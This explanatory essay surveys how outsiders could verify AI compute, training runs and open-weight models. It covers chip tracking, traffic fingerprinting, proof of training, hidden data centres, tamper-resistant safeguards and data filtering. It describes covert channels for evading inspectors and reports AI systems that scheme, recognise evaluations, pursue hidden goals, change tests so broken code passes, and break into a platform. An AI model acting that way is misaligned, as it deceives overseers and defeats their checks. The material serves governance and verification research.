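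The association had a better case for calling the technology "untested". Running the software on 100,000 chips shows that it works when owners cooperate, but gives little evidence of how well it would catch an owner who fakes delays or never connects the chips. Trade groups have argued that the technology needs validation at global scale before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund replies that this is a catch-22, since nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it. A phased requirement would avoid the problem by starting in the countries where diversion is most common and having inspectors check the results.

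The choice of mechanism may matter more than whether one is feasible. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that, according to MIT Technology Review, signals from the chip are the hardest of the bill's options to evade, and that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September that they were also the cheapest. Even so, the bill would only help officials locate chips. If one turned up in Shanghai, they could investigate the seller but couldn't switch the chip off. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence and verify it before they could connect.

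## Can outsiders verify what a data centre is computing?

An authority can know where a chip is without knowing whether the chip is serving customers or training a prohibited model. If an inspector doubts a developer's claim that its chips did only permitted work, the best evidence would include the model's weights, the training data and customers' messages, which the developer will not hand over.

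Under existing rules, regulators mostly trust developers instead of verifying what they compute. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report large training runs. Ansari points out that in both cases regulators relied on the companies' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

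### Why developers are asking for checks

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems build their successors. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and soon had more than 1,200. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

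Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want to be able to slow down later, with a third party to confirm that everyone is doing so, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies can't just agree among themselves. Everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down together, but a company that slows down alone loses to its rivals, so a promise to slow down is worth little unless the others can check it.

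Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. They say it is unclear how much automated research will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. They still recommend developing verification technology, because it would make agreements possible between parties that distrust each other. Axios lists two further objections to pacing: roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to AI, and American officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Reliable verification would weaken the second objection but not the first.

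### Declarations and inspections

The simplest approach is to make owners declare their chips and sites, then send inspectors. Under "Plan A", a proposed agreement between the United States and China, chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Critics called this a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, and a month's supply still costs about $14. The comparison works well for registration, but counting chips doesn't reveal what they have computed, whereas counting pills gives a pharmacy inspector most of the information they need.

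Companies could also declare what they use their chips for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every hour of chip time with the user, the model and the type of work. A pacing agreement could then limit the share of chip time spent on making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen say this basic system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They say extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If all of that error concealed forbidden work, a company with 100,000 chips could secretly use about 6,000 of them.

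Inspectors could compare these logs with physical evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a strict regime in which every AI chip sits in a monitored building. Inspectors have access to the chips, tamper-proof cameras film them, and instruments measure power use and network traffic. If inspectors can't verify what some of the hardware is doing, the owner must switch it off.

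Power and traffic measurements can help reveal what a data centre is computing. Ansari cites software that used such measurements to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested the software against a developer that disguises its work, and recognising training doesn't establish whether it was permitted.

### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

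An inspector can learn more by rerunning a recorded job and checking that it gives the same result. This requires a record that the developer can't alter afterwards, which is possible with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data changes the hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash. An inspector can therefore store hashes without seeing the data, then later demand the data that matches one of them.

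Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, designed a device that would do this for all the data entering and leaving a cluster. It sits between the cluster and the outside world, just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. The chips must have no other connection to the outside. A customer's request would go through these steps:

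1. The data centre decrypts the request and passes it to the device.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header where somebody could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hash to the inspector. The request continues to the chips, and the reply goes through the same process on its way out.
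4. The developer stores the full request and reply.
5. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which runs the model again and checks the result without showing the inspector the data.

The second step matters because small choices can leak a lot of data. Each packet has a port number, which the receiving computer uses to direct it to the right program. If a sender uses port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1, 1,000 requests a second can carry about 10 megabytes of hidden data a day.

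Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The hashes travel to the inspector along an optical fibre, and a passive splitter, which divides the light, gives the developer a copy of everything sent. The developer can calculate the hashes independently and confirm that nothing else went out. The developer's equipment also re-times the hashes, in case the inspector's processor is sending information through their timing. A second splitter lets the inspector confirm that this equipment didn't alter the hashes.

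The device also needs random numbers to overwrite the headers, and a side that chose them alone could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly.

The developer also has to worry that the inspector could guess the text behind a hash. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered a single token, the inspector could hash all 200,000 and see which one matched. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

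Storage would be affordable. By one calculation, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce at most about 1,260 petabytes of data a year for the developer to keep. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre.

Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much. They argue that the parts already exist. For example, other researchers have built hardware that rewrites packets at full speed, and the German stock exchange uses similar network taps to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. That seems plausible, but the demonstration would still have to survive attacks by experts.

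The largest known gap is that a developer can hide data in a model's replies. Rerunning a model can give slightly different numbers, so the checker has to tolerate some differences in the replies, which leaves room for hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reruns would close the gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes them easier. Until inspectors can rely on exact reruns, a developer might be able to smuggle out a secretly trained model in ordinary replies to customers.

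A developer could also still do secret work inside the cluster, because the device only prevents large results from leaving. A single bit is enough to report whether an experiment succeeded, and a developer could send about 1,000 bits a day just by faking hardware failures. An inspector therefore has to account for the chips' time as well. If 40 percent of a cluster's capacity appears idle, for example, the inspector has to find out whether it really was.

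### How many samples are enough?

Rerunning everything would require a second data centre, so the inspector has to rely on samples. If a share *p* of the records is illicit and the inspector checks *k* records at random, the chance of catching at least one illicit record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 1 percent illicit and 300 samples, that chance is about 95 percent, and it is about the same for a billion records as for a million.

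The last column of the table shows how much computing each share represents on 100,000 chips over a year, if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Illicit share | Chance that 300 samples catch it | Samples needed for 95 percent | Hidden operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 29 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

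On a cluster of this size, one percent is more than the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's extra duties begin, so an inspector would probably want a few thousand samples. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200, which would give a 96 percent chance of catching misreporting of 0.1 percent.

The calculation assumes that each record covers the same amount of work, that the checker detects any illicit job it examines, and that the developer can't predict which records the inspector will pick. Most importantly, it assumes the records are complete. If the developer did its forbidden work on chips that left no record, the inspector could check every record and find nothing wrong.

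### Proof of training

A frontier training run is too large to repeat, since doing so could take another 30,000 chips and three months. Proof of training, which Koopmanschap and Barten trace to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, lets an inspector check it in pieces. During the run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights. The developer immediately gives the inspector a hash of each checkpoint and of the data and settings used to reach the next one. After the run, the inspector picks some intervals between checkpoints at random. A secure facility loads the checkpoint at the start of each interval, trains it on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

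Shorter intervals between checkpoints reduce the share of the run that has to be repeated. With a checkpoint every hour, a 90-day run has 2,160 intervals, and checking 300 of them means repeating 14 percent of the run. With one every five minutes, there are about 26,000 intervals, and checking 300 repeats just over 1 percent. At one terabyte per checkpoint, the developer would have to store 26 petabytes, which would cost under €500,000 at the hard-drive prices that Cankaya and colleagues use. Real checkpoints also contain the training program's working data, so the total could be several times higher.

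Small numerical differences are a problem here too, because the checker has to decide how close a match must be. A valid proof shows how the developer trained the declared model, but it can't rule out that the developer also trained another one unless the inspector knows what all the chips were doing.

Cryptographers are working on a way to verify a model's replies without rerunning the model. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Proving every reply would therefore be impractical, but proving one randomly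 chosen reply in a thousand would add only 7 to 9 percent to the chip time.

Anthropic says such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). They would help most with a rule about which models a company may offer. An inspector checking for secret training would learn little from them, because they cover only replies, not the chips' other computations.

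### Undeclared sites

None of these methods can check a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the third to fail first as the compute needed to reach dangerous capabilities falls. The table combines their account of what a site looks like from outside with the time the site would need for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

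| Size in H100 equivalents | What an observer could see | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large facility, difficult but not impossible to conceal | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years |

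The 10,000-chip threshold comes largely from one study of satellite images. Its software found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also say that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is hiding it.

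Sales records give a rough upper limit on the number of hidden AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If a treaty also tracked every new chip, inspectors would only have to find the ones that were already hidden when tracking began.

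A hidden site with 1,000 chips isn't much use for frontier training today. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, in a little over four years the same site could take a month to train a model as capable as one trained today with 10²⁶ operations. A search designed to find only sites large enough to train today's frontier models would then miss smaller sites able to reproduce them.

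States could also hide chips in the sea, where satellites can't see them. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100 equivalents in sealed pods on the seabed. The cluster would need 75 to 100 pods of 2 megawatts each, and each pod would be larger than any underwater pod that has been independently verified. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by replugging or cleaning a cable, which they can't do inside a sealed pod. A determined state could install many spares instead, but this would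 be very expensive and cause long delays.

Underwater pods of chips would be hard to find once they were running. Currents would disperse the heat before satellites could detect it, and a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to pick up the transformers, which sound much like other electrical equipment at sea. Construction would be easier to spot, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide chips in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, so inspectors should search on land first.

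### The price of certainty

Rival governments also have to decide how much to reveal. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that every gain in certainty can expose more secrets, while limiting that exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more intrusive checks. It adds that a country in the lead may not want any monitoring if it believes a large enough lead would be decisive.

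Fingerprinting reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it. An inspector who receives only hashes still learns when the cluster is busy and roughly how much traffic it handles. The secure facility also has to process real data, and someone has to guard both the facility and the cluster against hidden connections. The design by Cankaya and colleagues removes the need for a processor that both sides trust, but it doesn't cover this physical security, so both sides still have to trust the facility.

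In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes that for now a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat cutting the power as the reliable last resort. An inspector can confirm that a building is using no electricity without seeing any model weights, but a shutdown would also cut off customers who depend on the building's permitted work.

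## Can a model still be regulated once its weights are public?

Checks on a data centre work only while the model stays with an owner inspectors can find. Once a developer publishes the weights, people no authority has registered can get copies and change the model. Lessig worked through a similar problem with software in the 1990s.

### What open code does to a government's rule

Lessig (1999) argues in *The Limits in Open Code* that a government's power to regulate through software depends partly on who controls the software. Programmers write readable source code and convert it into object code, which is very hard for people to read. A company that sells closed software supplies only the object code. If a government makes the company add a monitoring function, customers will find the function hard to detect and even harder to remove. Open software comes with its source code, so users can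 find the function, remove it and share the modified version.

His example is Netscape, whose browser protected web traffic with an encryption protocol called SSL. The French government wanted a version it could decrypt, and Netscape reportedly replied that there was little it could do. Netscape had made the browser's code public, so even if it had built the French version, users could have replaced it with another. SSL was also an open standard that Netscape did not control.

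Lessig thought local governments could regulate the internet far more easily if many people carried digital certificates proving who they were, whether the software was open or closed. For instance, a website could turn away anyone without a certificate, and visitors couldn't get around this by changing the software on their own computers.

His argument applies only partly to weights, because users can't see a control by reading them, as they can with open software. But they can still remove the safeguards the developer trained in, just as users of open software can replace a control. A government therefore can't rely on published weights to enforce its rules, just as it couldn't rely on open code.

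However, published weights protect users less well than published source code does. Lessig valued open code partly as a check on state power, and readable source code helps users confirm that a program has no hidden functions. A developer could train a hidden behaviour into a model, under pressure from a government or for its own reasons, and users might never discover it, even with the weights.

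### What the developer can still do

Developers can choose how much control to give up. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of options between a closed service and a free download. Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, produced the guide with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, which has a commercial interest in open weights. The table compares the main options.

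| Form of release | What the developer can observe | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service through an interface | Accounts, requests and replies | The model and its filters, for everyone at once | Access for one user or all of them |
| Vetted access on the developer's systems | The same, for a few known users | The same | The same |
| Download by vetted users | Who received a copy, but not what they do with it | Only later versions | Nothing by technical means, though a contract can require deletion |
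| Staged access | Whatever the current stage allows | Whatever the current stage allows | The next stage, until the weights are out |
| Full release | Download counts, and modified versions that people post publicly | Only later versions, which users may ignore | Nothing |

Even the first row overstates what developers know. A company that offers its model as a service can read the requests, but it often knows little about the products its customers build. Limiting downloads to vetted users can also fail, as the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights showed.

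Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and let selected security partners test it in controlled settings before offering it more widely as a service. It published the weights two weeks later. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the company used those two weeks for safety evaluations because the model was so capable at cybersecurity. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* reports Z.AI's claim that it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Two weeks gives the maintainers of that many projects little time to fix the vulnerabilities a new model can find.

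Once a staged release is complete, the developer has no more control over the model than if it had released the weights immediately. The value of staging depends on what people learn or repair before the last stage, and on whether the developer is willing to stop. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release if the model crosses a "red line", such as a serious biological threat. They also want developers to set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, and to test the most dangerous version that a well-funded group could make from the weights.

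Developers often defend a release by arguing that it adds little to the risk from models already available. Tse and colleagues accept this comparison but warn that small increases can accumulate. If ten successive releases each raised the likelihood of an attack by 10 percent, the attack would end up about 2.6 times as likely, even though each release had looked acceptable on its own.

### Training a model to resist modification

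If a developer can't supervise a model after release, it could try to build limits into the weights that further training doesn't remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR, the best-known early attempt.

They began with Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and gave it an ordinary safeguard that suppressed knowledge useful for weapons. They then repeated a training loop 750 times. In each round, a simulated attacker trained the model a little further to recover the knowledge. The program measured how well the attacker had done and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. In simplified form, the method looks for weights *θ* that minimise

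λ₁ × (dangerous knowledge left after an attack on *θ*) + λ₂ × (general ability lost).

The two λs set the balance between the goals. For biology, λ₁ was 4 and λ₂ was 1. Without the second term, the program could succeed by filling the model with noise, which would make it safe but useless.

To test the result, Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the model in up to 26 ways, then gave it multiple-choice questions on harmless topics that stand in for dangerous ones. Random guessing would score 25 percent on these questions.

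| Subject | Score with no safeguard | Best earlier method, after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge, before and after adding TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR held up much better than earlier methods, but it lowered general knowledge by 8 to 13 points, as the last column shows. A developer that accepted that loss would lose customers to one that didn't. TAR also did much less to preserve refusals. After modification, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 64 percent of the time, against 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. Some attacks unlike those in the training loop also worked better than the rest.

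Later evidence was worse for TAR. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left it out of their comparison in *Deep Ignorance* because it was expensive and delicate. They cite two studies in which TAR resisted further training poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated skills.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests one reason safeguards like TAR are fragile. Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase when they learn from an enormous collection of text. A safeguard added afterwards tends to hide knowledge that is still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore tried to stop the model from learning such knowledge at all.

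The researchers searched the training text for a list of suspicious terms. The simpler version of their filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In a more careful version, used for the last phase of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with the filter and some without.

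The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge but far worse on the biology questions. Even when attacked with further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, they held up better than models with the best safeguards added after training, which failed more than ten times sooner. Unrelated further training, such as a business might do for its own purposes, quickly undid those safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

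Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the data the models were originally trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues say it is not a large amount in absolute terms. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good material, because even their harmless test set and its questions cost over $200,000 to make. That difficulty would not stop a government, though it might stop a lone amateur.

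Filtering has two other weaknesses. A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies a document containing it, though this matters less when the user could have understood the document without help. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general conduct, such as a willingness to be abusive, which a model can pick up from almost any text. No combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack.

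Work published in 2026 mostly supports them:

- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further by actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining as well as filtering it out. To bring their model, with 1 billion weights, up to the level of an unfiltered one on medical text, an attacker needed over 20 times as much further training text as with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something related, teaching their model false biology, and found no clear benefit.
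- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that work with proteins instead of words. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and did not harm their other abilities. The effect was stronger in larger models, the largest of which had 3 billion weights. The paper still calls the protection of open-weight models "an unsolved problem".
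- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) favours filtering over safeguards added later, but warns that it is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses.

That warning is serious for cybersecurity. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data and still sell a good coding assistant, but it can't leave out everything that helps a model find flaws in software, because programmers need the same skill to fix them. Filtering is therefore a promising control for biology, but a poor one for the abilities that led Z.AI to delay GLM-5.3.

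Nobody has shown publicly that filtering works on a model near the frontier. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion weights, over 100 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A larger model might infer the missing facts from the rest of its training data, though the protein results suggest otherwise. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so a legislature would have to require filtering a year or more before it saw any benefit.

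### The case for publishing anyway

Supporters of open weights see benefits as well as drawbacks in the developer's loss of control. Outsiders can check a company's claims about its model and do some research on its internal workings that would be impossible through an interface. Smaller firms can build products without paying to train their own model, which weakens the few companies that can afford to train one. A hospital can run the model on its own machines so that patients' records never leave the building, and speakers of a language that big developers neglect can adapt the model to it.

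They also value independence. If Anthropic's customers had been running copies of published weights when the US government suspended two of the company's models in June 2026, they could have kept using those models. A legislature therefore can't fully protect this independence and also keep the power to halt a model.

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox* from the position of countries that can't train frontier models. He cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud centres offering the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent. He argues that almost every other country must choose between adapting published weights and sending data to a foreign company.

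Gomes says that restricting open weights may make people less safe unless governments also provide a supervised alternative. He argues that people who still want the technology will use unapproved tools, smuggled chips or suppliers in countries with laxer rules, where regulators see less. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

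He would leave the weights open and enforce the rules through hardware, using devices such as the FlexHEG guarantee processor. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly to an authority. The most capable models would run only on approved hardware, with safeguards against unauthorised copying.

The evidence for displacement is too weak to support the argument. Smugglers evaded chip controls, and the surveyed employees used public tools that their employers had banned. Neither case shows what happens when a developer keeps a new frontier model's weights private. Gomes argues more convincingly that one country can't contain weights that a developer elsewhere has already published.

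His hardware rules would also miss much of what worries him. He criticises the EU's AI Act because the most dangerous modifications take too little computation to reach its thresholds, but his own requirement to record training also applies only above a threshold. He accepts that older chips would remain outside the system for years, and compares this to the gradual removal of lead from petrol. But every litre of unleaded petrol reduced the harm a little, whereas a single unmonitored cluster could be enough to help make a biological weapon. And if a model can run only on approved hardware, its users lose much of the independence that made open weights attractive.

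Tse and colleagues suggest compromises short of full release, such as giving vetted researchers and auditors controlled access, or letting only approved users download the model. These would preserve much of the outside scrutiny but do less for independence, since somebody would still decide who was approved.

### Rules that still work after release

By Lessig's reasoning about certificates, if a government can't put its rule in the part of a system that users can change, it can look for other parts they can't change.

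Hosting companies are the most promising targets for regulation. GLM-5.3 needs at least ten 80-gigabyte data-centre chips just to hold its weights at one byte each. Even the compressed versions need substantial hardware, according to ilsoftware.it. Many users will therefore pay a cloud company to run the model. Like the developer of a closed model, that company has user accounts, sees requests and can refuse service. An authority can require it to check customers' identities and report suspected misuse. Regulating hosts works much less well for small models that run on a laptop, and small models keep improving.

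Z.AI has imposed a private rule of this kind. IT之家 reports that the GLM-5.3 licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual turnover to undergo a security review before offering the model to others as a service. That covers the largest cloud companies, but someone planning a crime would probably look for a small host that does fewer checks on its customers.

Websites such as Hugging Face, where people download weights, are another kind of host. They can remove a dangerous version, but they can't recall the copies people already have. Tse and colleagues add that conditions on a model's use often disappear when someone modifies it and uploads the result.

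Rules can also apply to deployers, the organisations that use a model. A bank that uses an open model to assess loans is as easy to find as one that uses a closed model, and a regulator can hold it to the same standard. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a company that sells software under its own name, or substantially modifies it, is liable for defects as if it had made the product. Free software supplied outside any business is exempt. The EU also treats someone who significantly changes a general-purpose model as its new provider and gives them a provider's duties. But as Gomes points out, a person can remove a model's safeguards without changing it enough to qualify.

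Laws against harmful uses such as fraud still apply when the offender used an open model. But offenders are hard to find, because people who run their own copy can switch off the watermarks and logs that would help investigators. Punishment also comes too late for the worst harms, so governments need controls at some other stage. For example, they can require DNA synthesis companies to check orders for dangerous sequences, much as a country can control ammunition when it can't control files for printed guns.

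Just before release is usually the last time one known company controls every copy of a model. A law could require that company to test modified versions of the model, filter its training data, or delay release until software makers have had time to prepare. But the law would bind only developers in its jurisdiction. Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so an American ban on publishing a dangerous capability would not delay its spread for long unless China adopted a similar one.

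## Can models be built so that inspectors can check them?

A law that requires testing before release is useful only if the tests can reveal the problems the law is meant to address. Whether they can depends on both how the developer built the model and how much of it inspectors are allowed to see.

### What experts could check in 2023

Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, asked how far experts could vet an AI system against existing requirements. They used two checklists for public bodies that buy AI, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum. For each technical requirement, they listed what experts could already do, what needed better technical methods, and what engineers could not settle without help from fields such as law and social science. The table gives some of their examples.

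| Requirement | Experts could already | Needed technical progress | Needed other disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the training data | Find outliers and mislabelled examples | Check the data with access only to the finished model | Decide what counts as consent |
| Monitor the system in use | Raise an alarm when a chosen measure leaves its normal range | Watch many measures without constant false alarms | Decide how much change is acceptable |
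| Explain the whole model | Build readable models for simple tables of data | Make large models readable | Decide who should get which information |
| Explain one decision | Find the smallest change to an application that would reverse it | Do the same for images and text | Define a "meaningful" explanation |
| Set the right goal | Split some tasks into parts and evaluate each | Measure whether a mathematical goal matches the policy | Agree on the policy |

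False alarms are a problem because they add up. If a monitor tracks 200 independent measures, and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on any day, engineers will get at least one on about 87 percent of days. If they make the monitor less sensitive, they will miss more real faults.

The last column includes problems that engineering would not reveal. Shen and colleagues describe healthcare software that predicted patients' costs without bias, but its users treated cost as a measure of illness. Minority patients had less access to care and so cost less, which made them look healthier than they were.

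Much of the third column remains unsolved. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists verifying a model's properties and making audits verifiable as open problems. Many models now work as agents over long tasks, so inspectors have more behavior to check. Many also write out their reasoning first, which gives inspectors a new kind of evidence.

Shen and colleagues assumed there would be enough qualified experts, which now looks optimistic. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies building them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered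 far less reliable than human researchers (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, Mother Jones, 2026).

### What each level of access reveals

An inspector who sees only outputs can still discover a lot. In 2020, users noticed that Twitter's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an auditing bill, describes an older case. In the 1980s, American Airlines ran a booking system that also listed other airlines' flights. An audit found that the system put American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president then told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for creating the system. Only his testimony established that the company intended the pattern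 the audit had found.

Outputs are weaker evidence about a model that can tell when someone is testing it. The earlier calculation, in which 1,000 clean trials put the failure rate below about 0.3 percent, assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may distort results. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, another 1,000 trials of the same kind won't show how it behaves in use.

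An inspector who has the weights can remove the safeguards and train the model further, as a determined attacker would, to find out what it can do. The inspector can also record the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers, such as those that accompany false statements. But a probe that works on known examples may miss a kind of deception that those examples don't include.

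Training records can show where a behaviour came from. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The sample is small, and the comparison can't show whether the three teams succeeded because of the weights or the data, but it supports giving inspectors more than the ability to send prompts.

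Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, is assessing four claims about OpenAI's models. thezvi reproduces the list in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. "Subversion" here means covertly working against the developer's intentions. The right-hand column gives the main evidence an inspector would need for each claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, scoring rules and records of changes made during the run |
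| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The models, including unreleased versions, and computing power for testing |
| Models have not attempted subversion inside the company | Logs of internal use and the incidents that monitors flagged |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The models' reasoning and the tools that monitor it |

An inspector who can see only a model's outputs could make some progress on checking the second claim and almost none on the others. Staff can help with all four, because they know which tests the company abandoned and which results surprised people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

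### Keeping the reasoning readable

The fourth claim depends on the chain of thought, the intermediate text that many models write before they answer or act. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a program, and the model instead changes the test so that the broken program passes. An inspector who sees only the test result will think the fix worked, but the chain of thought may include the decision to change the test.

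Developers partly determine whether a model's reasoning is readable. They could build models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of text, which might be more efficient but would leave inspectors much less to read. They also decide how long to keep the reasoning and who may see it.

Safety research already relies on models' written reasoning. OpenAI and Apollo tested models for covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They then trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI says the results rely on researchers being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

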